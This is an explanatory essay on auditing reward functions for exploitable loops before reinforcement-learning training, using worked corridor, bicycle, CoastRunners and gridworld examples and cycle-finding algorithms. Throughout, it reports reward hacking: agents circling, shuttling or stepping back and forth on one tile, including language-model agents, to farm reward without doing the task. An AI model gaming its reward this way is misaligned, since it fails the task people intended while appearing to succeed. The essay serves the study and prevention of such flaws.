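# Checking reward specifications for exploitable loops before training

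## Reward functions, loops and what can be checked before training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and shifts towards behaviour that collects more of it. The reward specification determines those numbers. It can be a formula, an automaton, a logical objective, a test suite or a trained model. Designers mean it to express a task, but it often does so imperfectly. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly on the reward as written but fails the task. One form is the exploitable loop, a sequence of steps that the agent can repeat to collect more reward than it would get from completing the task. In one racing game, for example, a boat kept circling to collect bonuses and never finished the race.

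Designers often find such loops only after training an agent and watching what it does. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests that most designers of rewards for self-driving cars work by trial and error, retuning the reward when a bad loophole shows up. A static audit examines the reward specification before anyone optimises a policy against it.

### A small Markov decision process

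The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a robot should leave a building through a corridor with two cells, A and B. It starts in A, and the exit is beyond B. The robot has two actions, forward and back. Going back from B returns it to A, and going back in A leaves it there because a wall is behind it. Each action always has the same result in a given cell, so all transition probabilities are 0 or 1 (on a slippery floor, some would be in between). To encourage progress, the designer gives a reward of 1 for the step from A to B, 5 for the step from B through the exit,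 and 0 for anything else. The robot receives no reward after it exits.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. This robot has only three deterministic policies that differ in what actually happens:

- *finish*: forward in A, forward in B, out of the building;
- *shuttle*: forward in A, back in B, and so on forever;
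- *wait*: back in A, against the wall, forever.

The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return. *Finish* has the value 1 + 5γ. *Shuttle* earns 1 on every second step, so its value is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²). *Wait* has the value 0.

With γ = 0.9, finishing is worth 5.5 and shuttling about 5.26, so an agent that maximises return leaves the building. With γ = 0.95, finishing is worth 5.75 and shuttling about 10.26, so the agent never leaves. The best policy changes near γ = 0.905. Shuttling for a while and then leaving always has a value between those of the other two policies, so it never beats both. The reward function is the same in both cases, and only the discount factor, which many engineers treat as a training setting, differs.

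### When a cycle is a flaw

A cycle is a sequence of steps that ends in the state where it began. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps, and its average reward is that total divided by the number of steps. The cycle from A to B and back has a total of 1 and an average of 0.5. The average is better for comparing cycles, because a ten-step cycle with a total of 3 yields less over time than this two-step cycle with a total of 1. When γ is close to 1, repeating a cycle forever yields roughly its average reward divided by (1 − γ). For *shuttle* at γ = 0.95, this estimate is 10 and the exact value is 10.26. Finding the cycle with the highest average reward in a graph is a well-studied problem with efficient algorithms.

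A cycle with a positive average reward can be intended. If the robot's job were to patrol the two cells, the designer would want the same cycle with the same rewards. Balancing tasks also call for a cycle. In one common version of pole balancing, the agent receives −1 when the pole falls and 0 on every other step, so a fall after K safe steps gives a return of −γᴷ. The agent does best by postponing the fall forever, and this intended behaviour is a cycle with an average reward of zero.

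A loop is exploitable when it yields more reward than doing the intended task, even if its average reward is not positive. Suppose the designer of the corridor removed all positive rewards and penalized the robot 2 points for opening the exit door. Waiting at the wall, a one-step loop with zero reward, would then score higher than leaving. The corridor is a small example of a pattern that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* illustrates as a common loophole, in which an agent circles in physical space, repeatedly collecting reward for progress without ever reaching the goal.

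### False alarms and missed flaws

The word "static" comes from software engineering, where static analysis means examining a program without running it. *A Brief Introduction to Static Analysis* (Blackshear, 2012) starts from Rice's theorem, which establishes that no general method can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Analysts therefore approximate. A sound analysis considers every behaviour the program can have and usually some that it cannot, so it catches all violations of the property but may also raise false alarms. An analysis that considers too few behaviours can miss violations, even if all the ones it reports are real.

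Both errors can also occur when checking rewards. Suppose the door between A and B locks behind the robot. An audit that ignores the lock uses a graph with moves the robot can't make, so it reports a shuttle loop that can't happen. If the door stays open but the auditor leaves the action "back" out of the model because nobody expected the robot to use it, the audit misses a real loop.

Coarse arithmetic can also cause false alarms. Blackshear's worked example is sign analysis, which replaces every number with its sign, so adding two positives gives a positive but adding a positive and a negative gives "unknown". If a cycle gives a reward of 1 and then a penalty of 3, the result is "unknown", and a sound audit has to flag the cycle even though its total reward is −2 per lap.

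Heuristic checks lack that guarantee. FindBugs, which checks Java programs for 45 known bug patterns, is not sound but has proved useful. A similar tool for reward functions might flag any reward for progress that has no matching penalty for retreat, which would quickly catch the corridor's flaw. But a clean result from a heuristic check shows only that no listed pattern matched, whereas one from a sound audit rules out every flaw of the stated type within the model the audit used.

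*In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto on program analysis, observes that all realistic whole-program analysis tools are deliberately unsound in places, because fully covering difficult language features would make them too slow or too imprecise to use. It proposes the word "soundy" for an analysis that is sound apart from specific, well-identified omissions, and asks tool builders to declare those omissions. It is sensible to ask the same of reward audits. Rice's theorem applies to a reward that consists of arbitrary code run on whatever an agent submits, though not to a small MDP with known transition probabilities and rewards, which a computer can solve exactly.

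### What the auditor has to work with

Some audits have only the text of the reward function to work from. An auditor can tell from the text which events earn reward, whether they can earn it more than once, whether anything offsets it, and whether the rewards for progress are derived from a potential function (a number for each state, whose differences can be added to a reward without changing which policies are optimal). In the corridor example, the text is enough to show that going back and forth would earn reward if the robot could do it, but whether the robot can go back depends on the building.

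With an environment model that describes which states can follow which, an auditor can list the cycles that exist, compute their average rewards and compare them with the return of the intended behaviour. The result is only as good as the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how much a small error can matter. In its worst-case example, one state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other is a dead end with no reward. One action is safe, the other leads to the dead end with a small probability, and the model swaps the two. If that probability is 1 in 100 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the safe policy has a return of 100 and the risky one about 50, but the model ranks the risky one higher. The model is wrong by one percentage point per step, and the error compounds over a long horizon.

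Other audits use samples from a starting policy, which is the agent's behaviour before it is trained against the reward. A language model has too many states to list, but an auditor can collect a few thousand answers and measure how often each trick already occurs and how often the grader rewards it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) combines these two rates to predict which of the tricks training will amplify when the grader is also a language model.

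How often a policy exploits a flaw in samples taken before training is not enough to predict how quickly the exploit will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on coding tasks and records the step at which at least half of the sampled attempts were hacks. Policies that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that step, and its timing also depended on the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate. The paper's simulator predicts the median step for a given training set-up with a relative error of 11.3 per cent, but it learns from smaller training runs in the same environment, so it is not strictly a static audit.

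The other gap in checks made before training is behaviour that the starting policy never shows. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes how the developer used agents to search its training environments for hacks before training. The developer kept auditing during training because the improving policy might discover shortcuts that the search had missed.

### Intent as a second reward

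These inputs do not determine what the designer wanted. The corridor robot that should leave and the one that should patrol can have identical states, transitions, rewards and discount factors. To call the loop a flaw in one case but not the other, an auditor needs information from outside the MDP, such as a goal state, a list of forbidden outcomes or an example of the right behaviour.

Writing down the intent is itself error-prone. Blackshear gives sorting as an example. The obvious requirement is that each number in the output be no larger than the next, but a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, which is easy to forget.

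Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, express intent as a second reward function. One function is the proxy, which the agent optimises, and the other is the true reward. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are *hackable* over a set of policies if switching from one policy to another can improve the score on one reward and worsen it on the other. If no switch does this, the rewards are *unhackable*. Two cases of unhackability are uninteresting. In the first, one reward is *trivial*, which means it gives every policy in the set the same value. In the second, the rewards are *equivalent*, which means they rank all the policies identically.

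For the corridor, let the true reward be 1 for passing the exit and 0 otherwise. The table gives the policies' values at γ = 0.9 and adds a fourth, stochastic policy called *dawdle*, which goes forward with probability 1/2 on each step in A and always goes forward in B.

| Policy | Designer's reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| *finish* | 5.50 | 0.90 |
| *shuttle* | 5.26 | 0 |
| *wait* | 0 | 0 |
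| *dawdle* | 5.00 | 0.82 |

The two rewards are unhackable among the three deterministic policies because they never rank two policies in opposite orders. The designer's reward ranks *finish* above *shuttle* and *shuttle* above *wait*, while the true reward ranks *finish* first and ties the other two. The case is non-trivial because the rankings differ. Raising γ to 0.95 puts *shuttle* above *finish* under the designer's reward, which makes the two rewards hackable.

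Allowing *dawdle* makes the rewards hackable even at γ = 0.9, because moving from *dawdle* to *shuttle* raises the designer's reward from 5.00 to 5.26 but lowers the true reward from 0.82 to 0. Something like this must happen, according to the first theorem of Skalse and colleagues. They prove that in any environment, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies are equivalent on that set.

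The proof uses visit counts, the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the visit counts. If two rewards are not equivalent, their lines of equal value cross, and in the wedge between the lines one value rises while the other falls. When action probabilities can vary freely, some policy lies in that wedge. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, does not prevent this, because the probabilities can still vary in every direction within those sets. *Shuttle* and *dawdle*, for example, are both within 0.5 of the best score.

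The second theorem gives a more favourable result for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. It shows that for any reward there is another that is non-trivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with respect to it. The argument gradually changes the original reward into its negative. Two policies must tie before their ranking can flip, and the reward at the first tie has the required properties.

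As first published, the theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this condition is too weak. With only *finish* and *shuttle*, any non-trivial reward must rank one above the other, so two non-trivial rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies the same way and hackable if they don't. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line, so three policies can be enough, as they are in the corridor.

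Unhackable pairs on finite sets can be fragile. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, with a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the pair is unhackable. If the third room's true value is 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the first two rooms (true value 2.5) above cleaning the third alone.

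The same authors caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is symmetric, so it also counts behaviours that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which an agent in training is unlikely to find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not establish whether the trained policy will do good or harm. The theorem implies that proxies are almost always hackable over stochastic policies, so an auditor learns little by asking whether a given proxy is hackable. It is more useful to ask whether a particular behaviour outscores the intended one, by how much, and whether training is likely to reach it.

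Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find unhackability too restrictive, and they define hacking relative to a base policy, such as the agent's behaviour before training. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. The designer's reward in the corridor is a reasonable proxy for any base policy that sometimes leaves the building, because the step that earns the true reward also earns the most proxy reward. At γ = 0.95, an agent that is optimal for the designer's reward shuttles forever and earns no true reward, which is less than every such base policy earns.

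## A bicycle that rode in circles: testing shaping rewards

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal 1000 metres away. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing stage. The agent received the bicycle's lean, the lean's first and second derivatives, and the handlebars' angle and turning speed. At each time step it chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only feedback was a punishment for falling. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could stay upright for 1000 seconds.

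Riding to a goal is harder to learn because an agent that steers at random will hardly ever travel a kilometre in the right direction, so it rarely receives the reward for arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides the agent while it learns. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

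If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, a bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres is rewarded for getting about 60 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap. It loses those 60 metres during the other half without penalty. After 17 laps it has collected as much shaping reward as a straight ride to the goal would earn, and it can keep collecting more.

An auditor could have found this loop by reading the reward and knowing that a bicycle can turn around, but could not have told from the reward alone how easily the agent would find it. Randløv and Alstrøm point out that riding a bicycle in circles of a certain radius is physically very stable, so an agent that had just learned to balance was already close to the exploit. According to Laud's *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Randløv and Alstrøm tuned the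 shaping function by hand to get a suitable trade-off between balance and direction.

### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy alone

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe to add and traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards of other kinds. Their safe form starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping reward

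F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that adding F to the reward of any MDP leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards of a run that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The terms for every other state between the first and the last cancel in the same way, so the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence that amount because it does not choose its starting state.

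Every policy's value from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same constant. Klassen (2016) notes in lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the original and shaped rewards are equivalent and therefore unhackable.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any shaping reward F that does not come from a potential may make a suboptimal policy look best "unless further assumptions are made" about the MDP. Roughly, such an F can give different amounts of shaping to two equally long routes between the same states. Someone free to choose the task reward can then make the route that earns less shaping slightly better, by less than that difference, and the shaped agent will take the worse route. But the same F may do no harm in a particular environment with a particular task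 reward.

### The test on a graph

An auditor can use the theorem to check shaping rewards before training. The auditor lists the possible transitions and the shaping reward for each, then checks whether some potential function Φ produces those rewards.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the condition is F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the graph is strongly connected, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other, a potential exists exactly when the shaping rewards around every cycle add up to zero. If a potential exists, the rewards around a cycle that starts and ends at s₀ telescope to Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0. Conversely, if every cycle adds up to zero, we can choose a root state, set its potential to 0, and let Φ(s) be the total shaping reward along any path from the root to s. Every path to s gives the same total, because if two paths differed, adding the same return path to each would create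 two cycles with different sums, which couldn't both be zero.

A graph can have exponentially many cycles, but the auditor does not need to list them:

1. Start at the root and build a spanning tree, which reaches every state by exactly one path.
2. Work outwards along the tree, setting Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + F(s, s′) for each step.
3. For every transition outside the tree, check that F(s, s′) equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

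This takes time proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions. If step 3 fails, the auditor can use the failing transition and the tree to show the designer two routes to the same state with different totals.

Klassen's slides contain a small bicycle problem to try this on. Four states stand in a line with a goal after the last. Each step along the line gives a reward of −1, and the step into the goal gives 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right along the line. With the bonus, a step right gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so an agent can go back and forth indefinitely and gain 1 per lap. In the audit, the tree gives the four states the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. The first step back should have a shaping reward of −3, but the designer gave it 0, so the check fails. With −3 on every backward step, the check passes and each lap gives −2, as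 it did before shaping.

Checking only cycles can miss a flaw when the graph is not strongly connected. Suppose two one-way roads of equal length lead from the same start to the goal, and the designer puts a bonus on one of them. There are no cycles, so the cycle check passes, but no potential can produce that bonus. The tree method catches the flaw if the auditor ignores the direction of the arrows when building the tree and reverses the sign of F when following an arrow backwards.

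With discounting, each transition gives one linear equation in the unknown potentials, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = F(s, s′). The auditor solves these equations or finds that they have no solution. The root's potential can no longer be chosen freely, because any cycle through the root s₀ determines it. If the cycle has L steps, its discounted shaping sum must equal (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀).

In the corridor example, the 5 points for leaving are the task reward and the 1 point for stepping from A to B is shaping. Backing into the wall in A earns no shaping, so γΦ(A) − Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(A) must be 0. The step to B earns 1, so Φ(B) must be 1/γ. The step back to A should then earn −1/γ, but the designer gave it 0, so no Φ fits all three steps. A failed test is only a warning, though, and at γ = 0.9 the robot still leaves the building, as it would without the bonus.

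Solving for Φ also gives the corrected penalties. At γ = 0.95, where the uncorrected reward makes the robot shuttle forever, the step back should have a penalty of about 1.05. The step through the exit should have the same penalty if the potential outside the building is 0. Finishing is then worth 4.75, the same as without shaping, and shuttling is worth 0.

A real bicycle's position and speed are continuous, so an auditor can't list every transition. The auditor can instead divide the state space into a grid, which introduces some error, or read the code to check whether it computes the bonus as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a function of the state, s is the old state and s′ is the new one.

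### A positive cycle that is harmless

It is tempting to skip the equations and simply flag every cycle that pays. Discounted shaping defeats that shortcut. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, let γ be 0.99, and put the agent 10 steps away. If it stands still, each step earns

0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = 0.1.

Standing still is a cycle of length one with a positive reward, and the agent can repeat it forever. A detector that looks for positive cycles would report standing still in every state except the goal.

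An agent that stands still ten steps from the goal earns a shaping reward of 0.1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If the agent walks to the goal, a step from distance d earns 0.99 + 0.01d, and the discounted total over the ten steps is also 10, because the sum telescopes and Φ is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. A task reward of 1 on the tenth step adds about 0.91 after discounting, so walking is worth about 10.91 and standing still 10.

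Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that a cycle earns nothing under potential-based shaping. Individual steps and whole laps can earn reward, and the theorem guarantees only that no policy can raise its total by looping. An audit that solves for Φ will rightly pass the example. An audit that searches for the highest-reward cycle will too, if it compares that cycle with the discounted return of finishing the task instead of treating a positive sum as proof of a flaw.

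The shaping reward in this example stops being harmless if the agent is trained with a different discount factor from the one in the shaping formula. Suppose a designer keeps 0.99 in the formula but scores the agent on its undiscounted total reward. Walking to the goal earns 10.45 in shaping reward, while standing still earns 0.1 per step without limit and so has earned more after 105 steps. An auditor can catch this by comparing the two discount factors in the configuration.

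### Where runs end

In a run that stops, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not decay to zero. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the original theorem covers tasks that go on forever or end in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. For tasks with separate episodes, the usual rule, which goes back to a 2017 paper by Grześ, is that the potential must be zero in every terminal state (Müller and Kudenko, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Designers can easily break this rule, because a formula such as "minus the distance to the goal" gives a nonzero value when a crash ends the run short of the goal.

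The mistake can change the best policy. Suppose Φ is 20 minus the straight-line distance to the goal, γ = 0.99, and the agent starts at distance 10. A trap lies nine steps along the straight line, one cell short of the goal and on the wrong side of a wall. Falling into it ends the run with no task reward. The real route round the wall takes 40 steps and earns 1 on arrival. If the designer leaves Φ at 19 in the trap and 20 at the goal, the trap is worth 19 × 0.99⁹ − 10, or about 7.4. The goal is worth only about 4.1, because its larger final potential arrives 31 steps later. With both terminal potentials set to zero, each route gets the same −10 from shaping, so the task reward makes the goal worth more.

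The zero rule can also backfire under a time limit if the designer applies it only to true endings. With the same Φ and a limit of 50 steps, an agent that waits next to the goal until time runs out keeps a final potential of 19, worth 11.5 after discounting, for a total of about 1.5. Reaching the goal resets the potential to zero and yields −10 plus a task reward of less than 1, so the agent does better by waiting. To prevent this, the potential has to be zero at the time limit as well, or the limit has to be long enough for discounting to make the remaining potential negligible. With γ = 0.99 and 324 steps, only about 4 per cent of the final potential remains.

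Some systems also change the potential during training. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that reads images and text helps to supply a potential that keeps improving as the agent learns. The guarantee still holds if each step subtracts the old state's potential as it was when the agent left and adds the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. Before training, an auditor can check that the code does this, but cannot check potentials that do not exist yet. Bahrpeyma points out that the pairing can fail in the many learners that store and reuse old transitions. If the software recomputes the arrival term with a newer potential but keeps the old departure term, the sum no longer telescopes.

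Other modern shaping rewards were never potential-based. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by language models and does not claim that they are policy-invariant, because they omit the discount correction and may include extra terms such as stagnation penalties. The paper singles out bonuses that repeat on every step, which can give an agent more reward for delaying the end of a task. The test would reject all of these rewards, including harmless ones, so a rejection is a reason to examine the particular environment more closely.

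### Unchanged optimum, changed learning

A shaping reward that passes the test leaves the best policies unchanged, but training may still fail to find them. Laud observes that Ng and colleagues did little analysis of which potentials speed up learning and which slow it down. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a reason to expect a difference. Many learners keep a table of Q-values, their current estimates of the return from each action in each state. A learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose table is initially filled with the values of Φ. The potential is therefore a first guess about where value lies, and a poor guess can slow learning.

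*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) measured how much this matters by training 160 agents on two small navigation tasks. In both, the agent must reach the far corner of a 9 × 9 grid within 324 steps by passing through the only opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where touching it ends the episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the grid. The learning algorithm, PPO, and its settings stayed the same, and only the reward varied, with ten runs per condition. The researchers registered their main comparisons before running them.

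One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both were scaled to −1 at the start and set to zero in terminal states. A third reward had the same flaw as the bicycle's reward. It used the straight-line potential but rewarded only progress, max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), and did not penalize moving away from the goal. The table gives the area under the success curve, which is the average success rate over all of training.

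| Reward during training | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Plus straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Plus shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Plus progress-only bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | not run | not run |

None of the 20 agents with the progress-only bonus learned either task, and at the end of training they looped in nearly every test run. A calculation on paper shows why. Moving between two neighbouring cells and back takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118. Repeating this forever at γ = 0.99 gives a discounted return of about 2.0, which is comparable to the return from reaching the goal. This result most supports checking rewards before training, because the bonus and the straight-line potential use the same information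 about distance and differ only in whether the sum telescopes.

Both potentials pass the test, but agents trained with them performed very differently. On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the plain task reward by 0.27 with the larger view (p = 0.0499, barely significant) and by 0.35 with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit. Agents trained on the task reward alone mostly failed because they could not find the opening in the barrier. The shortest path leads through that opening, while the straight line often points at the barrier.

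The straight-line potential also caused more deaths early in training. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53 per cent of its training runs ended in lava, against 22.5 per cent with the task reward alone. This happens because Φ is set to zero in terminal states and is negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava raises it to zero and gives an immediate bonus. Halfway along the route, that bonus is about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. The totals even out over a whole run, so dying is never the best policy, but a new agent that reacts to immediate rewards hasn't yet learned this. For a robot that trains on real hardware, those early deaths could matter more than the final policy.

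On the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of 10 agents trained with even the better potential, the shortest-path one, never learned, while all 10 trained on the task reward alone did. In the failed runs, an agent that looped until time ran out collected 2.5 to 2.8 points without discounting, more than the 2.1 for reaching the goal. This looks like the reward for standing still in the earlier example, and it probably affected training because PPO learns from short stretches of rescaled reward, not the full discounted return.

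Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states, which turns the reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of 10 agents still never learned, so that reward cannot be the whole cause. They suggest that an agent with a small view may be unable to learn value estimates that depend on its position in the whole grid, or that rescaling the rewards caused the failures, but they tested neither. They added this experiment after seeing the first results. Its 10 runs per condition on two small grids give only a rough idea of how often such failures occur.

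## A boat race that was never finished: searching for profitable cycles

Randløv and Alstrøm wrote their own shaping reward, whereas the reward in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, came with the game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that its researchers trained to maximise this score, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

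DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The zero-sum test for shaping rewards would flag the lagoon circle, but it would also flag any circuit that hits targets, including a normal lap of the course. An auditor of this game needs to know which cycle earns the most reward and whether it earns more than finishing the race.

### The game as a graph

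The auditor can draw the game as a graph in which each node is a state, each arrow is a move, and each arrow carries a reward. OpenAI's account gives no point values or distances, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, and take three places in and around the lagoon, P, Q and R, with ten time steps between neighbours. The boat can make four moves:

- P to Q, past two targets, for 20 points;
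- Q to P, past one target, for 10 points;
- Q to R, past one target, for 10 points;
- R to P, past one target, for 10 points.

The small circle from P to Q and back earns 30 points in 20 steps, and the wider circuit through R earns 40 points in 30 steps. The finish line is 60 steps from P, and the boat can't return from it, so no cycle passes through it and the search can skip it for now.

### Finding a cycle that pays

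The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, finds shortest paths and detects cycles with a negative total cost. Reversing the sign of every reward turns profitable cycles into negative ones. In terms of rewards, it works like this:

1. Choose a starting place and record a total of 0 for it. The other places have no total yet.
2. Go through all the arrows. If the total at the start of an arrow plus its reward beats the total recorded at its end, update the record and note which arrow did it.
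3. Repeat step 2 until the number of rounds is one less than the number of places.
4. Run one more round. If any total still rises, a profitable cycle exists. Follow the noted arrows backwards until a place repeats.

The search starts at P, and each round uses the totals from the round before. The first round gives Q a total of 20. The second raises P to 30 and gives R 30. The third, extra round raises P to 40 and Q to 50. With three places, a route that never repeats a place has at most two moves, so the third-round gains must come from a route containing a profitable cycle. Tracing backwards from Q leads to P, then R, then Q again, so the algorithm reports the wider circuit.

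With n states and m arrows, this takes time proportional to n × m. A graph with a million states and four arrows from each can take four trillion updates. For arbitrary real-valued rewards, no faster method was known for decades. Khanna and Song (2026), in *An $n^{2+o(1)}$ Time Algorithm for Single-Source Negative Weight Shortest Paths*, give a randomised algorithm that takes only slightly more than n² time, which is close to the best possible when most pairs of states have an arrow between them. Game graphs usually have few arrows per state, and their rewards are often whole numbers. For whole-number rewards, Haeupler, Jiang and Saranurak (2025), in *Deterministic Negative-Weight Shortest Paths in Nearly Linear Time via Path Covers*, give an algorithm that takes time nearly proportional to m and uses no randomness.

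### Finding the cycle with the best average

Bellman–Ford returned the circuit through R, which yields 13.3 points per move, although the small circle yields 15. Karp (1978) gives a method that finds the best average directly. His paper minimises the average, and the version below maximises it. Let D_k(v) be the highest total reward of any route from the start to v with exactly k moves. The values for the lagoon, with P as the start, are as follows, with a dash where no such route exists.

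| Moves | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 20 | – |
| 2 | 30 | – | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | – |

Each row comes from the one above by adding one more move. With n states, the best average is

λ* = max over v of min over k < n of [D_n(v) − D_k(v)] / (n − k),

leaving out the dashes. For P, the candidates are (40 − 0)/3 = 13.3 and (40 − 30)/1 = 10, so the minimum is 10. For Q there is only (50 − 20)/2 = 15. The larger of the two is 15 points per move, or 1.5 per time step. To recover the cycle, take the three-move route to Q, which is P, Q, P, Q, and extract the two-move cycle inside it.

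Karp's proof begins by subtracting the same constant from every reward. This lowers both sides of the formula by that constant, so the proof only needs to cover graphs whose best cycle averages zero. In such a graph, going round a cycle can't raise the total, so a best route to any v needs fewer than n moves. No n-move route beats it, so the minimum over k is never above zero. The minimum equals zero at the v where the agent ends up if it takes a best route to a zero-average cycle and keeps circling until it has made n moves.

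The method takes time proportional to n × m and assumes that every state can reach every other state. If some states can't, the auditor splits the graph into parts where they all can and runs the method on each part. For whole-number rewards, *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time* (2023) gives a randomised algorithm that finds the best cycle in nearly linear time.

### A tie between the loop and the lap

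Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small version of the CoastRunners problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the layout as a ring of eight cells around a central wall, with an arrow tile in the middle of each side. The agent is meant to drive laps. It earns 3 points for entering an arrow tile clockwise and loses 1 point for every step.

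A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrow tiles, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points, an average of 0.5 per step. Stepping onto one arrow tile and back off earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps, which is also 0.5 per step. From the starting corner, both behaviours earn the same sequence of rewards, 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, so their discounted returns are equal at every discount factor.

Karp's method would return 0.5 and might report the lap, which would look reassuring. The auditor can avoid this by blocking the intended behaviour and searching again. Deleting the moves between two neighbouring cells makes laps impossible, but the best remaining cycle still averages 0.5.

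When two behaviours earn the same reward, the learning process determines which one the agent adopts. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) notes that an agent trained only on this reward discovers the exploit by itself. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the task into text and trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on it. All of them ended up stepping back and forth on one tile. In 50 steps, the two largest earned about 22 out of a possible 25 and made almost no progress round the track. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove laps without any training on the task and earned 24. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the difference to exploration, because the trained models found the nearby reward at once and never tried a full lap.

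### Random transitions and end components

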